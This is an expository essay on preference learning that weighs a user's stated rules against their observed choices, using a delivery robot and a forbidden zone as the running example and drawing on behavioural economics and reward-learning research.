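When a system learns from a real person, someone has to decide whether to treat the person's stated weights or the weights that fit their choices as true. The delivery robot's user has marked the zone as forbidden, which the learner reads as a weight of 100, but their choices fit a weight of 30. Under either weight, the detour is better if it takes less than 30 seconds, and crossing is better if the detour takes more than 100. Between 30 and 100 seconds, the better route depends on which weight is used. If the detour takes 50 seconds, taking it leaves the user 20 seconds worse off if the weight is really 30, and crossing leaves them 50 seconds worse off if it is really 100.

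An answer is an error only in relation to some set of weights. A learner that takes 100 as the true weight and treats every crossing as noise has therefore already assumed that the choice was the mistake. Dismissing the marking as careless assumes instead that the choice was correct. Repeating the query does not show which assumption is right, because a user who misjudges the zone in the same way every time will keep giving the same answer.

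### The case for choices

The argument for following choices has three premises:

1. When people compare two routes, they can see the consequences of each.
2. When people write rules, they may not foresee what the rules will cost.
3. A judgement made with the consequences in view is a better guide to what a person wants than one made without them.

Wilde and colleagues reason this way about their factory users, nearly all of whom accepted breaches of their own rules once they saw how much time this saved.

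The first premise can fail because people can see an outcome and still misjudge how much it will matter to them. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, describe an experiment in which long-term heroin addicts put a money value on a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those who were going without, although all were choosing for the same familiar situation. A user who compares routes in a quiet office may similarly underestimate how unpleasant it is to have a robot drive past while they work.

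As for the second premise, the user may know exactly what they give up by following the rule and have made it to restrain their own later choices. Kőszegi and Rabin describe someone who picks candy whenever candy and an apple are both available, but would be happiest if only the apple were. Letting this person choose between the two menus may not reveal that preference, because they may dislike admitting that they cannot resist temptation. A user who forbids the zone because they know they take shortcuts when in a hurry is in the same position, and their crossings are the behaviour the rule was meant to prevent.

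The preference reversals that Slovic and Lichtenstein found count against the third premise. In their version at a Las Vegas casino, one bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and the other a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. As Slovic reports in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), 87 per cent of the people who chose the safer bet then asked a higher price for the riskier one. They saw the same chances and payoffs both times, so seeing the consequences did not determine their answer. A later study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman attributed 90 per cent of such reversals to the difference between choosing and pricing, and mostly to people pricing the riskier bet higher than their choices implied. Slovic adds that this does not mean the choice is the true preference and the price is an error.

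The reversals refute the premise only if it means that choices are authoritative whenever people have the facts. They do not show that an uninformed judgement is as good as an informed one. A user who marked the zone without knowing that the detour would take 50 seconds still has a reason to revise the marking.

### The case for stated weights

The opposite argument also has three premises:

1. People who state a rule reflect on deliveries in general, while people who choose react to one pair of routes.
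2. People endorse what they state, and would defend it to someone else.
3. A statement does not depend on how the learner happens to frame a query.

The weight a user settles on after reflection may depend on which arguments they have heard. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky of a pair of gambles on which many people violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued for the other side.

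People may endorse whatever is easiest to justify, and that can be a choice. Slovic describes an experiment in which people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer; 41 per cent reversed their preference in this way. He suggests that choosing brings reasons to mind, and that the reasons for clean air are nobler. The choice in that experiment was easier to defend than the stated price, so relying on what people endorse would have favoured the choice.

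The claim about framing is the least secure of the three. In another of Slovic's examples, people chose between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life, and 67 per cent picked that one. Others saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Across many such problems, the more important attribute counted for more when people chose than when they supplied a number. If pedestrians' safety is the more important attribute on the factory floor, asking users for a number of seconds may give it a lower weight than comparisons would.

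The delivery robot's user departs from that pattern, since the marking implies a higher weight than the choices do. But the user never gave a number, and the 100 came from the learner translating "forbidden" into the top of its range. Asking the user for a number would introduce other distortions. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and a slider's starting position could affect a stated weight in the same way.

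Slovic concludes that when options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, people often construct a preference while they answer. If so, the user may have had no weight for the zone, neither 30 nor 100, until someone asked. Economists tried hard to refute the evidence from preference reversals, but the reversals persisted when Grether and Plott designed experiments around 13 possible objections. Later experimenters did eliminate them, in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Those participants may have discovered what they wanted, or they may only have learned to answer in a way that avoided the penalties. Slovic's conclusion also applies less to familiar decisions. A supervisor who has routed vehicles around the same zone for years may well have a settled weight for it.

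### Inferring preferences and mistakes together

Economists face the same problem when they use people's choices to judge what makes those people better off. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin describe mistakes as actions people would not take if they could fully assess the consequences. They propose identifying a mistake where the preference is obvious, then correcting for it where the preference is unclear.

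Their example is a person who bets on coin flips. After three heads in a row, the person prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. Since more money is better, they must believe that tails is now more likely than heads. After three heads, they also prefer four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Given their mistaken belief, they are giving up a piece of fruit for what they think is a better chance of getting oranges, so they must like oranges more than apples.

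The delivery robot's learner could do something similar if the screen did not show travel times. Suppose the user is indifferent between a straight route of 80 seconds and a winding one of 60, neither of which breaks a rule. If the user cares only about time when choosing between them, they overestimate the winding route by 20 seconds. Suppose also that they overestimate every winding route by this amount, that every detour around the zone is winding, and that the user starts crossing the zone when the detour adds 30 seconds. That detour seems to them to add 50 seconds, so their weight for the zone is 50, and the robot should take detours of up to 50 seconds.

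The correction depends on an assumption that no choice can confirm. If the user dislikes winding routes, the extra 20 seconds is a real drawback, and the robot should keep to detours of up to 30 seconds. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that any pattern of choices is compatible with any claim about what makes a person better off, even if the person is fully rational. They see this as a reason to state assumptions openly. Rees-Jones (2024) reports in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* that researchers increasingly do so, by modelling people's welfare separately from the forces that lead them to unwise decisions.

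Other economists define welfare directly in terms of choice, so that they don't have to say which choices are mistakes. On a strict version of this approach, one option is better than another only if the person never picks the other when both are available, however the choice is presented. If the marking counts as one of the user's choices, the detour is better below 30 seconds and the crossing is better above 100. The approach doesn't rank the two options between 30 and 100 seconds, which is the only range where the robot needs a ranking.

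### Why behaviour alone cannot identify the weights

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a more general result. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure, biases included, that turns the reward into behaviour. The learner sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. This is true because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

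In the delivery robot example, the user takes the detour when it is shorter than 30 seconds and lets the robot cross when it is longer. The table gives four explanations that predict the same choice for every detour length except exactly 30 seconds. For each, it also gives the option that would be better for the user if the detour took 50 seconds.

| Weight of the zone and of a second | How the user decides | Better option |
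|---|---|---|
| 30 and 1 | Picks the lower cost | Cross |
| 100 and 1 | Counts each second of delay as 3⅓ seconds, then picks the lower cost | Detour |
| −30 and −1 | Picks the higher cost | Detour |
| 0 and 0 | Crosses out of habit when the detour exceeds 30 seconds | Neither |

More comparisons of this kind cannot show which of these explanations is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the ambiguity remains even if the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. Without any assumption about the planner, which maps the person's objective to their choices, a robot cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

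When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Running an explanation's planner on its reward reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour. Some absurd explanations are nearly that simple, such as one that combines a reward of zero with a fixed habit, or one that rewards the person for doing exactly what they did. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

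In the table, simplicity favours a weight of 30 over a weight of 100, because the explanation with 100 needs an extra factor. This is not evidence that people lack such biases. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a realistic account of a person to be more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. They present this as a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments. The rest of their argument assumes a programming language that can briefly express steps such as reversing a sign.

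To break the tie, the learner needs *normative assumptions* (Armstrong and Mindermann's term), which cannot be learned from observing behaviour. Assuming that delay is bad excludes the explanation with negative weights, and assuming that the user cares about the outcome excludes pure habit. The choice between 30 and 100 depends on whether people count seconds correctly when a screen displays them, or whether a marking on a map expresses what they really want.

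Evidence about how a person decides can help too. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The steps in her reasoning differ between the two cases even though her action is the same. An observer who could read those steps would still have to know what each one referred to.

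In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest a broader assumption called *resource rationality*, that people make good use of limited time and attention. It lets a learner expect some errors and not others. A user is unlikely to count each second as more than three seconds, because reading two travel times takes little effort, but could easily neglect to imagine everyone who might walk through the zone, which takes more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may avoid the ambiguity, and it does give the learner a reason to prefer some explanations over others. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply in practice. Resource rationality is also a normative assumption, so it meets their demand for one but doesn't refute their result.

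### Statements and choices as two kinds of evidence

A learner can treat both stated weights and choices as evidence about the same hidden reward, without making either authoritative. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) takes this approach, modelling every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, each of which corresponds to some robot behaviour. In a comparison, the options are the two routes, and in a statement, they are the things the person could have said. The instruction "Do not go into the water" is consistent with a robot that never moves, but someone who wanted that would have said so. Likewise, if a user knows they could draw a reduced-speed zone but draws an area of avoidance instead, that is evidence that slowing down is not enough.

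This approach can resolve an apparent conflict. Jeon and colleagues interpret a stated reward as one that produces good behaviour in the situations the user had in mind. If the user was thinking of a delivery with a 20-second detour when they marked the zone, any weight above 20 would have produced the route they wanted, so the marking is consistent with a weight of 30.

When a conflict remains, the learner multiplies the probabilities of all the evidence:

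belief in w ∝ initial belief in w × chance of the statement given w × chance of each choice given w

In the model of Jeon and colleagues, each piece of evidence has its own rationality parameter. A simpler version with constant error rates shows how much depends on these assumed reliabilities. Suppose that *w* is either 30 or 100, with equal initial probability, and that the user's marking indicates 100. Let *s* be the chance that a statement indicates the correct weight, and let choices be 85 per cent accurate. If the user then lets the robot cross *n* times when the detour takes 50 seconds,

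odds of 100 against 30 = s/(1 − s) × (0.15/0.85)ⁿ

The table gives the resulting belief that the weight is 100.

| Assumed reliability of statements | After 1 crossing | After 2 | After 3 | After any large number, with a 10% chance of a constant bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 29% | 7% | 1% | 19% |
| 90% | 61% | 22% | 5% | 47% |
| 99% | 95% | 76% | 35% | 91% |

After one crossing, a learner that gives statements a 70 per cent chance of being correct infers that the weight is probably 30, while one that gives them a 90 per cent chance infers that it is probably 100. If errors are independent, enough crossings will outweigh any statement, because the user marks the zone once but chooses many times.

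The last column drops the assumption of independence. It allows a 10 per cent chance that a user with a weight of 100 has a bias that makes them cross as often as a user with a weight of 30 would. Under this model, no number of crossings can reduce the odds of 100 by more than a factor of ten. A designer who adopts it has therefore decided much of the question before the user answers anything. Disagreement between stated weights and choices is not enough to show which of them is unreliable.

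*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two sources of evidence with different ambiguities narrow down the reward further together than either does alone. If every detour passes the loading dock, for example, a statement about the horn can separate two penalties that the comparisons cannot. However, most kinds of data about a single environment seem to share similar ambiguities, according to the paper.

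If one of the error models is wrong, multiplying can produce a confident answer that neither source supports. Suppose the learner treats the marking as a measurement of 100 seconds with a standard deviation of 10, and the choices together as a measurement of 30 seconds with the same standard deviation. Multiplying the two normal curves gives an estimate of 65 seconds with a standard deviation of 7, so the learner is as certain as if the sources had agreed. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) recommend using a broader distribution over rewards in such cases, and propose an algorithm that they tested in a toy environment.

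For the delivery robot, the learner might keep every weight from 30 to 100. Under minimax regret, the robot would still take detours of up to 65 seconds, just as it would with an estimate of 65. But the range would also show that this limit could be wrong by up to 35 seconds, which is a reason to ask the user.

Jeon and colleagues also warn that a wrong model of the person can leave a robot with a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. They suggest designers of safety-critical systems may need to fix some constraints in advance. If a safety regulation forbids the zone, the learner should not treat the marking as evidence about the user's tastes.

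### Asking the person to resolve the conflict

The learner could show the user both the marking and the crossings, and ask which the robot should follow. It would need to ask only when a delivery's detour takes between 30 and 100 seconds. The user's reason may be more useful than the answer itself. "I didn't realise the detour was so long" supports the choices, "I was in a hurry" supports the marking, and "it's fine at night" suggests a missing feature.

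The reply is also evidence that can be wrong. After two crossings, the learner that trusts statements at 90 per cent has a belief of 22 per cent in a weight of 100. If the user now confirms the marking, and the learner trusts this reply at 90 per cent too, the belief rises to 72 per cent. That is too high if the user is only repeating the original statement without reconsidering it.

If people construct preferences while they answer, the wording of the question also affects the result. People may answer "Should the robot keep breaking your rule?" differently from "Should the robot keep wasting 50 seconds?" Slovic discusses the same difficulty in medicine, where the philosopher Douglas MacLean argues that a doctor who informs a patient helps construct the patient's preferences, and should do so consciously but without dominating the patient. Slovic, Gregory and Lichtenstein accept this role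 for environmental surveys. They recommend a structured procedure in which people work through each aspect of a decision and build a value they can defend.

A robot's designer could use part of that procedure by showing users the time saved and the people affected together, and varying which comes first. If users make the same judgment in both orders, the wording probably did not cause it.

### Whether preferences are the right target

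Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to both sides of the dispute because both assume that the system should satisfy the user's preferences. They argue that a preference ranks options but leaves out the reasons for the ranking, so it is a poor guide to new situations. Some values may also be impossible to compare on a single scale. Preferences change too, sometimes because people adapt to bad conditions, and some are unacceptable to other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align a system with standards that suit its social role, and they think the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

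They sketch a model in which people evaluate options separately on each value, weigh the values against one another where they can, and then decide. On this view, the marking and the choices may reflect different judgements rather than conflicting estimates of one number. The user may have marked the zone because driving there is unsafe, and crossed it because other values also mattered on that delivery. A learner that recorded both judgements could try to find out what made the difference.

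The objection is strongest when the outcome affects people other than the user. The pedestrians in the zone bear the risk, and neither the user's marking nor the user's choices show what risk the pedestrians would accept.

This argument is weaker for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward function when the system has a limited scope and people are willing to trade off their values, as in buying groceries or planning travel. Choosing between routes that are all safe enough fits that description. Their alternative also solves only part of the original problem. If workers and managers agree on a standard for the robot but routinely approve exceptions, someone still has to decide whether the agreement or the exceptions should guide the robot.

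Another reply is to aim for informed preferences, what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. This gives both sources a role, since comparisons supply facts the user lacked when drawing the map, and statements record what they thought on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution. It works when people change their minds because they have learned something, but offers no guidance when their values change and neither the old nor the new values are better informed.

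The learner may cause such a change itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard based only on expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes their wants. Suppose that after months of comparisons that emphasise time saved, the user's switching point falls from 30 seconds to 15. The robot would satisfy the user's choices equally well before and after. The original marking would still be useful, even if its weight was never accurate, because it records what the user wanted before the robot began asking.
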